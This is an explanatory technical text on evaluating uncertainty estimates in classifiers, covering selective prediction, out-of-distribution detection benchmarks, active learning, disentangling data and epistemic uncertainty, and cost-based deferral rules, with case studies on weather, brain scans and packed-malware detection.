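Suppose a classifier reads ten digits and gets seven right. Its answers, ordered from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, and then four right. The table shows its accuracy on the remaining digits as it rejects more digits, starting with the most uncertain.

| Digits rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
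| Correct answers left | 7 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 75% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting accuracy against the share of rejected digits gives the accuracy–rejection curve. The area under it, computed here as the average of the ten accuracies, is 87.2%. With a perfect uncertainty score, the three mistakes would be rejected first and the area would be 93.5%. Rejecting digits at random would give 70% on average.

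A classifier that gets nine digits right, but whose only mistake is its sixth most uncertain answer, has an area of 91.5%. This is higher than the area for the classifier with seven correct answers, although the uncertainty score is much worse. With nine correct answers, random rejection would give 90% and a perfect score 99%. To remove the effect of accuracy, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between the perfect area and the actual one by the gap between the perfect area and the random one. The result is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one. It is 0.27 for the classifier with seven correct answers and 0.83 for the one with nine.

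Even after this correction, selective prediction tests total uncertainty. Smudges and foreign letters both lead to wrong answers, so the best policy is to reject both, and a score that doesn't distinguish between them can perform just as well as one that does.

### Near and far OOD detection

Researchers usually report OOD detection separately for near and far unfamiliar images. For ImageNet classifiers, one common near set is SSB-hard, whose classes are those most easily confused with ImageNet's. Another is NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that its makers checked one by one to make sure none shows an ImageNet class. This check addresses the problem with STL-10, where most of the "unfamiliar" images showed familiar objects. The far sets include close-ups of textures and photographs of plant and animal species.

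This task has a best possible score, as Paplhám and colleagues explain. It is the ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which compares how common an input is in the unfamiliar and the familiar set. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio involves neither the labels nor the classifier's errors. An ideal prior network computes it, because the formula for its precision can be rewritten as

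$$\alpha_0(x) = K + \frac{\beta}{1 + \gamma\, r(x)}$$

which falls as $r$ rises. Training a prior network therefore amounts to training it for this test, provided that the unfamiliar test images resemble its unfamiliar training examples. A high score doesn't show that the network is ignorant about the inputs it flags. If crossed sevens are common in the unfamiliar set and rare in the familiar one, flagging them counts as a success even when the classifier reads every one correctly.

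### The 2026 benchmark on ImageNet

*probly* is a Python library whose developers used it for a large benchmark published in 2026. They started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet. They compared the plain network with 23 other methods, running each three times. For selective prediction, they used total uncertainty to choose which images to reject, where a method defines it. For OOD detection, they scored images by epistemic uncertainty, measured as each method's original paper proposes. The table gives percentages for some of the methods.

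| Method | Area under the accuracy–rejection curve | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The evidential network did worse than the plain network on all three measures. The posterior network had the lowest detection scores of all 24 entries, not far above chance, and the second-lowest result in selective prediction. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* had found both methods good at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones on ImageNet, but a network can do this well and still have a lower accuracy–rejection curve if it makes more mistakes.

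On CIFAR-10, evidential and posterior networks came much closer to the plain network. In selective prediction, they scored 98.7% and 98.9%, against 99.3% for the plain network. In far OOD detection, they scored 89.0% and 88.7%, against 91.2%. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Both methods start from a flat Dirichlet, so giving one class a probability of 90% takes 80 units of evidence with ten classes but about 9,000 with 1,000 classes. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so a posterior network can reach 9,000 units only where its density is well above 1.

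The library includes code for prior networks, but the benchmark doesn't test one. A prior network would also have trouble with many classes. With 1,000 classes and $\beta = 100$, a network that matched the reverse loss's targets exactly would give a clear image's correct class a probability of 9%. The mutual information would be 0.384 nats for that image and 0.422 for a completely unfamiliar one, so small errors could hide the difference unless $\beta$ is larger. A prior network also trains on unfamiliar images, which the other two methods don't use, and such images produced most of the gains in earlier detection tests. The benchmark therefore gives reason to doubt that the usual settings would work on ImageNet, but it is only indirect evidence about prior networks.

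The choice of measure also affects the results. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble, with no further training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all probability vectors within those limits. Using this score raised near OOD detection from 78.3% to 80.0%.

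The developers also tried an epistemic score that is zero whenever all members of an ensemble agree on the most likely class. This score lowered the AUROC on the species photographs from 77.1% to 53.6% for BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights.

### Active learning

In active learning, a network starts with a few labelled examples. In each of several rounds, it selects the unlabelled examples with the highest uncertainty scores, receives their labels and trains again. The test result is the network's average accuracy over the rounds.

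*probly*'s developers ran this test on measurements of capital letters (26 classes), on an artificial dataset with five classes, and on CIFAR-10. On the artificial dataset, the network began with 100 labels and received 100 more in each of 15 rounds. The table compares selection by epistemic and by total uncertainty. A dash means they did not run the method with total uncertainty. Margin selection takes the examples whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities, so it needs only one probability vector.

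| Method | Letters: epistemic, total | Artificial: epistemic, total | CIFAR-10: epistemic, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 96.0, 95.9 | 78.3, 85.7 | 84.3, 84.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.2, 96.3 | 65.5, 82.2 | 81.7, 81.7 |
| Posterior network | 88.0, 88.0 | 39.0, 39.1 | 79.5, – |
| Evidential network | 17.7, 17.7 | 60.6, 60.6 | 62.2, – |
| Plain network, random selection | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
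| Plain network, margin selection | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

Total uncertainty was usually at least as good as epistemic uncertainty, and on the artificial data it was far better. Exceptions included a network with a Bayesian last layer, which reached 81.8% with epistemic uncertainty and 77.9% with total. On the artificial data, no ensemble or other second-order method did as well as a plain network with randomly selected labels.

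These results weaken the usual argument that epistemic uncertainty identifies the examples worth labelling. The developers suggest that data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. More generally, Paplhám and colleagues argue that the ideal score for choosing one example to label is the expected fall in the retrained network's error over all inputs, whereas epistemic uncertainty describes only one input. A network may be very uncertain about the Hebrew letter vav in a set of unlabelled digits, but labelling it would hardly help the network read the digits.

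The test also does not separate the quality of the selection from the quality of the network. The evidential network averaged 17.7% accuracy on the letters, where a plain network with randomly selected examples averaged 93.4%. It had barely learned the task, and better examples would probably not have fixed that. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble with random selection matched the plain network with margin selection, so most of the ensemble's lead came from being a better classifier.

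### Agreement with human labels

Some datasets have many human labels per image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 51 for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If annotators split evenly between cat and dog on an image, it is presumably ambiguous, so a good estimate of its data uncertainty should be high.

Mucsányi and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates with the entropy of human annotators' labels on ImageNet. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Almost all the methods scored between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible score is below 1 because many images have the same label entropy, but nobody knows how far below. A high correlation would show that an estimate responds to ambiguity, but the estimate could still respond to unfamiliarity as well. Annotators may also disagree because some are careless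 or because a picture is too small to recognise.

Paplhám and colleagues use the same labels to test epistemic uncertainty. They treat the annotators' label shares as the true class probabilities $p^*$ and calculate the regret, which is the extra loss a network suffers because its prediction $q$ differs from them. With cross-entropy as the loss, the regret is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

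If the annotators split evenly between the labels 1 and 7, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has no regret, although it will be wrong half the time. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has a regret of 0.51 nats. A good epistemic score should be higher for the second prediction. For an exact Bayesian learner, mutual information equals its expected regret, so this test is closer than the others to what mutual information is supposed to measure.

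Fourteen methods were tested in this way. Their ranking on CIFAR-10H was largely unlike their rankings on out-of-distribution detection and active learning, and some methods were at the top of one list and the bottom of another. Each ranking was stable when the training was repeated, so chance does not explain the disagreement.

They also proved how the regret test relates to selective prediction. Suppose a system has to limit both its average loss and its average regret while accepting as many inputs as possible. If $A$ is the true data uncertainty and $E$ the regret, the best rule accepts an input when

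$$(1-\lambda)A(x) + \lambda E(x) \leq \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. A weight of ½ gives ordinary selective prediction by total uncertainty, and a weight of 1 gives the regret test.

The label shares are estimates, with a standard error of seven percentage points when 51 labels are evenly split, so a small regret may be noise. A network can also have no regret by luck. If it outputs the right probabilities for an image unlike any in its training data, the test treats a high epistemic score as a mistake, even though the training data gave no evidence that those probabilities were right.

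### Simulated data with known answers

Simulated data avoid both problems. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new numerical targets by drawing a function at random from a known family, calculating its value for each input and adding noise of known size. Because they know the family and the noise, they can work out which functions remain plausible given the training data. Combining the 13 datasets with three function families, four kinds of noise and two ways of covering the input range gave 312 tasks.

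They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected extra error of the network's prediction $\hat f(x)$ over all functions that are still plausible. For squared error, it has two parts:

$$\mathrm{EU}(x) = \mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + \big(\mathrm{E}[f(x)] - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose the plausible functions give 4 or 6 for some input, with equal probability, and the network predicts 7. The variance of the plausible values is 1 and the squared distance from their average to the prediction is 4, so the epistemic uncertainty is the sum, 5. If the network predicts 6 and the true value is 6, the regret is zero, but the epistemic uncertainty is still 2.

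They compared the estimates from 17 methods with these answers, using rank correlation. The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty. An evidential network was one of the two worst methods. The two best both use Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Every method's estimates correlated more strongly with the variance term than with the full epistemic uncertainty, so they mostly missed the network's bias.

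One of the best methods also constrains its network to preserve distances between inputs in its features, which keeps unrelated inputs from getting the same features. When Wizgall and colleagues added this constraint to other methods, the correlation rose by about 0.10 for four that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. The constraint made no difference to the epistemic estimates of ensembles or dropout.

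These tasks involve only predicting numbers from tables of measurements, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers. A rank correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the estimates. Methods did somewhat better when the functions came from a family similar to the methods' assumptions, but the same methods were best and worst for all three families.

### Whether the two estimates are separate

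A method that separates data and epistemic uncertainty should give two scores that can vary independently. Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy split to calculate both scores for twelve methods that output or sample a second-order distribution, including ensembles, dropout, evidential networks and posterior networks. On ImageNet, the two scores tended to rise together for every method, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

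Some of this correlation is genuine. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network gets less training on them. Noisier outcomes also make probabilities harder to estimate. After 100 flips, the estimated probability of heads has a standard error of 0.05 for a fair coin and 0.01 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. They obtained a correlation of 0.15 by taking the epistemic score from a method trained to detect corrupted images and the data score from a plain classifier.

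Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation between the two estimates need not mean failure. If a network's mistakes fall mostly on ambiguous images, the true quantities are strongly correlated too. Wizgall and colleagues measured this with the simulated data. The true data uncertainty and the true variance correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.57 for the evidential network's two estimates and 0.36 for an ensemble's. By this standard, the evidential estimates were somewhat too closely correlated, but the ensemble's were not. The link looked stronger when the researchers counted bias as part of epistemic uncertainty, but they concluded that earlier work had overstated the problem, at least for estimates of variance.

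A more direct test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call this property orthogonality and propose it as their main criterion in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Their ensemble, trained from scratch on ImageNet, passed for epistemic uncertainty but not for data uncertainty. Toure and Stephens credit de Jong and colleagues with a proof that valid estimates have to be correlated. They ran a similar test by adding wrong labels to the training data. When they trained the whole Bayesian network, their own epistemic score reacted less to the added noise than mutual information did. Both scores did much worse with a pretrained network.

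In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of a medical scan. They combined four ways of modelling data uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, including leaving it out, and trained the 19 valid combinations. Their three datasets show lungs, throats and eyes, and four or five specialists had outlined each image. If the two kinds of uncertainty were separate, success in OOD detection should depend on how a network models epistemic uncertainty. This held for ensembles, but the other networks' results also depended on how they modelled data uncertainty, especially for the lung scans.

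The researchers also calculated a number for how well the theory matched each result. If $U_c$ is the performance of the estimate that theory recommends for a task and $U_i$ that of the other one, the number is

$$\Delta = \frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the epistemic score and the data score do equally well. For example, if the epistemic score detects unfamiliar scans with an AUROC of 80% and the data score with 70%, $\Delta$ is 0.08. Most combinations had positive values, and ensembles had the most favourable ones. Christensen and colleagues caution that $\Delta$ does not measure statistical dependence directly and also reflects the task and the size of the network. They suggest that one possible cause of entanglement is that networks sometimes agree almost completely, which leaves their mutual information close to zero and total uncertainty almost equal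 to data uncertainty.

### Why good detection does not prove separation

Suppose a test set contains 100 foreign letters, 98 clear digits and two smudged digits. An uncertainty score that is 1 for every letter and smudged digit and 0 for every clear digit can't separate letters from smudged digits. Its AUROC is still 99%, because each letter outranks 98 of the 100 digits and ties with the other two, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC would fall to 75% if half of the digits were smudged, and to 50% if all of them were. Malinin and Gales saw this pattern with total entropy when they added noise to the digits. A detection test on clean images can't reveal the fault, because it contains very few familiar inputs that are hard to read.

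Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning a second-order distribution into a score, and the score that best detected corrupted images was often not an epistemic one, that is, a measure of disagreement. Their best second-order method for this task, a network with several output layers, did no better than a plain network when scored by the epistemic part of the entropy split.

Results also depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wine and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could pick out red wine. Red wines lie far from white ones, so distance to the training data alone gave an AUROC of 98%. The methods ranked much as they had against the true answers, and the evidential network came last of 17, at 48%. The researchers then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, so that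 only the combinations of measurements differed. On these wines, an ensemble did best at 67%, the evidential network rose to fourth at 57%, and the two methods that had matched the true answers most closely got 53% and 55%. This ranking had almost nothing in common with the ranking against the true answers. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine could still tell them apart, reaching 95%.

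## From an uncertainty score to a decision

A postal machine that has read a digit can act on its reading or pass the envelope to a clerk. The better choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. An uncertainty score doesn't directly give that probability.

### When to ask a person

Suppose a misread digit costs 100, in whatever unit the post office uses, and a clerk's check costs 5 and is always right. If the reading has a chance $r$ of being wrong, acting on it costs $100r$ on average, so the check is cheaper when $r$ is above 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule for an error that costs $L$, a review that costs $c$ and a reviewer who still gets a share $h$ of the cases wrong. Acting costs $rL$ and review costs $c + hL$, so the system should defer when

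$$r > h + \frac{c}{L}$$

If the clerk misreads 2% of the digits, the threshold rises from 5% to 7%. If the right side reaches 1, review is never worthwhile. In practice $h$ varies between inputs, and a clerk who sees only the smudged digit, without the rest of the address, may do little better than the machine.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18 °C, which can harm migrating salmon. An illustrative scenario assigns a loss of 100 to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a perfect expert review. If the classifier predicts that a day is safe, the only possible error is a miss, so the system should defer when the chance of error is above 1%. If it predicts a warm day, the threshold is 33%.

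When reviewers can't take every such case, they should review the ones with the largest expected saving. Reviewing a "safe" day with a 5% chance of error saves an expected 4 units, while reviewing a "warm" day with a 45% chance saves only 0.35. The expert should therefore review the "safe" day, even though the classifier is less uncertain about it.

The chance of error also has to be calculated for the result that somebody acts on. A machine that misreads each digit with a probability of 2% is below the 5% threshold for single digits. But a letter goes astray if any digit of its postcode is wrong, and if the errors are independent, the machine misreads 9.6% of five-digit postcodes.

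### From a score to a chance of error

The rule works only if $r$ is calibrated, meaning that when the system gives readings a 3% chance of error, about 3% of them are wrong. Measures of spread, such as mutual information, don't have this property. A prior network that matches the reverse loss's targets gives almost the same mutual information for a clear 1 and an evenly ambiguous smudge. But it is almost never wrong about the clear digit and is wrong half the time about the smudge, so no threshold on mutual information can implement the 5% rule.

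The network's top probability is closer to what the rule needs, but the target strength caps it at 92% for ten classes and $\beta = 100$. Taken literally, that cap implies at least an 8% chance of error on every digit, so the machine would send even the clear ones to a clerk.

The usual fix is to recalibrate the score on labelled examples held back from training. This means grouping the examples by score and using the share of mistakes in each group as the chance of error. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, while Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Either method can also convert mutual information into a chance of error, but clear and smudged digits with the same mutual information will then get the same value, an average of their separate error rates.

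Recalibration gives error rates only for the kind of data that was held out. Suppose the machine misread 2% of the held-out digits at some score, so it accepts readings with that score. In use, some foreign letters get the same score, and the machine misreads all of them. If letters make up 5% of the inputs at that score, the error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or 6.9%. A share of about 3% is enough to exceed the limit. The held-out digits include no foreign letters, so recalibrating on them would not reveal the problem.

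Yu and colleagues ran into both problems on real data. They trained a second model to estimate the river classifier's chance of error from six groups of signals, including its probability, the disagreement within an ensemble and the distance from the training data. On later years from the same station, this estimate ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own probability did, with an AUROC of 88.9% against 86.9%. But acting on it cost more, 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for a rule based on the probability alone. Much of the difference is due to the 1% threshold for "safe" days, because the second model had to learn to tell, say, a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance using 1,195 examples, of which only about 100 were errors. It sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% under the simple rule. With twelve other classifiers, the second model's estimate beat the simple rule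 on six, so neither approach is generally better.

The researchers added a fallback for days unlike the training data. If a day's measurements lay further from the training average than those of 95% of training days, the system treated the chance of error as at least 50%. At ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day, so the system sent every day for review. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but this result assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and have unlimited time. If reviews had been limited, the system would have had to choose among the flagged days using estimates from a different river.

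### Rare unfamiliar inputs

Detection tests often contain at least as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, but in use unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose a machine reads 10,000 characters, of which 1% are foreign letters and the rest digits, and its detector flags 90% of the letters and 5% of the digits. It flags 90 letters and 495 digits, so about 15% of the 585 flagged characters are letters. On a test set with equal numbers of letters and digits, about 95% would be letters.

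This is a good detector by the usual measure, the AUROC, which is about 98% if the scores of letters and digits follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the letters are, so it can't show how many of the alarms will be false.

With the costs from before, an alarm is worth checking if more than 5% of alarms are right, so the detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the table, we assume that the machine would have misread every foreign letter and read every digit correctly.

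| Share of foreign letters | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct | Cost of checking | Cost of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% | 6,750 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 2,925 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% | 2,543 | 900 |

The checks are no longer worthwhile when letters make up less than about 0.3% of the characters. The post office could then choose a stricter threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector still catches 43% of the letters at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if only one character in a thousand is a letter, 30% of the alarms are then correct. The best threshold therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the mail, which can't be learned from a benchmark. Clerks can estimate it by checking a random sample of the mail.

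### When two scores change the action

If the system can only act on its prediction or ask a clerk, a single calibrated probability of error is enough to decide, as long as clerks handle smudges and foreign letters equally well.

The reason for the doubt matters once there is an action that helps with only one kind. Suppose a second camera can read the name of the town for a cost of 1, and that this leaves only 2% of smudged digits misread. For a smudge, the total expected cost is 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than the clerk's 5. For the vav it is 101, because the town's name can't turn a Hebrew letter into a digit. If $w$ is the chance that the input is unfamiliar, the second camera costs

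$$1 + 2(1-w) + 100w = 3 + 98w$$

and is the better choice only when $w$ is below about 2%. Total entropy can't tell the two inputs apart. A measure of spread can, but the post office has to convert it into a probability first, and this again depends on how common foreign letters are.

In the example with 1% foreign letters, the detector leaves 9,415 characters unflagged, ten of which are foreign. The average $w$ across the unflagged characters is only 0.1%. But if all ten foreign letters are among 200 unflagged characters that look ambiguous, $w$ is 5% for those 200, and they should go to a clerk after all.

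Collecting new training data is a decision about a whole group of inputs. A high spread can help identify foreign letters, but whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many arrive. Suppose there are 100 a day. The clerks' checks on the 90 that the detector catches cost 450, and misreading the ten it misses costs 1,000. If labelling such letters and retraining the network costs 50,000 and ends these losses, it pays for itself in 35 days. With two letters a day, it would take almost five years.

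### Weather, traffic and brain scans

In most of the tests described so far, the unfamiliar inputs came from an unrelated dataset. For *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) collected data from working services whose conditions change. The team included both inventors of prior networks but used ensembles for its baselines. They noted that a prior network needs shifted training examples, which may not be feasible to obtain in many applications.

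The weather data contain 10 million records with 123 meteorological features each. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September 2018 and early April 2019. The shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates in May to July 2019. An ensemble of ten models based on decision trees correctly predicted the type of precipitation for 68.2% of familiar records and 46.7% of shifted ones.

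The table compares scores on two tasks, finding errors and detecting the shift. The figures for finding errors measure how well a score separates acceptable predictions from bad ones, averaged over all thresholds. The figures for detecting the shift are AUROCs. Higher is better for both.

| Prediction | Score | Finding errors | Detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Top probability (total) | 58.2 | 66.2 |
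| Precipitation | Mutual information (spread) | 57.0 | 83.4 |
| Temperature | Total variance | 52.4 | 66.0 |
| Temperature | Divergence between pairs of models (spread) | 50.4 | 79.9 |

If a forecaster only has to decide which predictions to withhold, a total uncertainty score works slightly better than a measure of spread. But a measure of spread is much better for detecting that the service has started to receive records from a new climate and needs training data from there.

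Other tasks in the collection didn't follow this pattern. For English-to-Russian translation, an ensemble trained mostly on news and parliamentary text was tested on Reddit posts with slang and missing punctuation. Total uncertainty alone detected the posts with an AUROC of 80.1%. In the driving task, models learned to predict the paths of other vehicles from scenes recorded in Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Prediction errors grew by about 30% on these scenes, but no score detected the shift with an AUROC above 53%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high in every scene, since nobody can know whether the car ahead will turn if it doesn't signal. *Forecasting the Past*, a 2026 study of shift detection, tests a gradient-based method on the same driving data.

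In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) added a medical task in which a network marks multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans. They trained it on 33 scans from four places in France and the Netherlands. On a normalised measure of overlap with the experts' markings, their best ensemble scored 71.4% on other scans from the same places and 59.5% on 74 scans from Lausanne, where the scanner and annotators were different.

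In one comparison, a less accurate system had less error left after review. On scans from Ljubljana, averaging several dropout passes lowered the overlap from 48.4% to 44.7%. Review was measured by the error that remains as a perfect reviewer corrects the most uncertain points first, averaged over all amounts of review. This error fell from 8.8 to 6.8 because the spread of the passes was a better guide to the mistakes than the entropy of a single pass.

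Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test how people use the scores. A doctor can't review a scan point by point, and it is unclear how to display the uncertainty at each point so that it helps rather than distracts. A similar question arises in their other new task, predicting the engine power a cargo ship needs, which shipping companies use to plan routes and fuel. The best ensemble's typical error rose from 1,243 kilowatts in familiar conditions to 1,895 in shifted ones. If a ship carries more fuel to allow for such errors, the reserve has to cover errors from every source, so total variance is the natural score. The researchers used it, but they didn't know how route-planning software should account for it.

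### Packed malware

*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) tested a prior network on malware detection. The classifiers predicted whether a Windows program was malicious from 2,381 features of the file. The training data came from EMBER, a collection of programs from 2017 and 2018. The shifted test data were 311,714 "packed" programs from another collection, UCSB. Packing compresses or disguises a program's contents. Malware authors use it to avoid detection, but legitimate companies also use it to protect their code.

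The researchers trained the prior network with the reverse loss. They had no natural set of unfamiliar programs, so they made one by altering ordinary files just enough for another network to misclassify them. They then averaged the prior network's probabilities with those of a strong classifier based on decision trees. For comparison, they combined the same trees with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. They chose each acceptance threshold on held-out EMBER files to balance the share of correct verdicts accepted against the share of wrong ones rejected.

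Both combined systems were about 99% accurate on EMBER itself, but only about 71% or 72% accurate on the packed files. Most of the errors were false alarms. The system with the prior network classified 79% of the harmless packed programs as malware.

The table shows what each system accepted without review. The last column follows from the counts in the study.

| System and score | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accepted verdicts that were wrong |
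|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, calibrated probability | 182,038 of 220,369 | 47,986 of 91,345 | 20.9% |
| Prior network, mutual information | 151,045 of 220,369 | 46,919 of 91,345 | 23.7% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 124,060 of 223,833 | 31,550 of 87,881 | 20.3% |
| Ensemble, conformal, probability | 111,811 of 223,833 | 20,037 of 87,881 | 15.2% |
| Ensemble, conformal, average entropy | 76,826 of 223,833 | 14,157 of 87,881 | 15.6% |

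The conformal systems compare a file's score with the scores of held-out files in the same class, and accept the classifier's prediction only if enough of those files look at least as unusual as it does.

The prior network's mutual information did worse than plain probability. It let through almost as many wrong verdicts and rejected 31,000 more correct ones. Yumlembam and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar training examples are the cause, which is plausible because a slightly altered ordinary program has little in common with a packed one. The comparison is also weak because the mutual information describes only the prior network, while the verdict and its probability also draw on the trees. The gap was wider on newer, unpacked programs from 2019 and 2020, where accuracy stayed high. Mutual information let through 221 of 2,423 wrong verdicts there, and probability let through only 74.

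The researchers recommend the system in the last row because it accepted the fewest wrong verdicts. But it also accepted far fewer verdicts overall, and a slightly larger share of them were wrong than in the row above. Its advantage therefore comes from accepting fewer verdicts, not from ranking the files better. Its score is the average entropy of the ensemble's members, the usual estimate of data uncertainty. On these unfamiliar files, it did about as well as the conformal system that used the members' disagreement and accepted 15,019 wrong verdicts.

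None of these policies would satisfy the 5% rule. If every error cost 100 and every review 5, reviewing all 311,714 files would cost 1.6 million, while the cheapest system in the table, in the last row, would cost 2.5 million. The thresholds came from files that the classifiers rarely got wrong, so they were far too lenient for files where more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

The ranking of the systems changes if missing a piece of malware is much worse than raising a false alarm. Using the prior network's mutual information let through 723 malware files, while using the probability from the same system let through 52. With the penalties from the river study (100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review), the total penalty would be about 231,000 for the probability and about 277,000 for the cautious ensemble in the last row. For the mutual information it would be about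 325,000, which is more than the 312,000 for reviewing every file.
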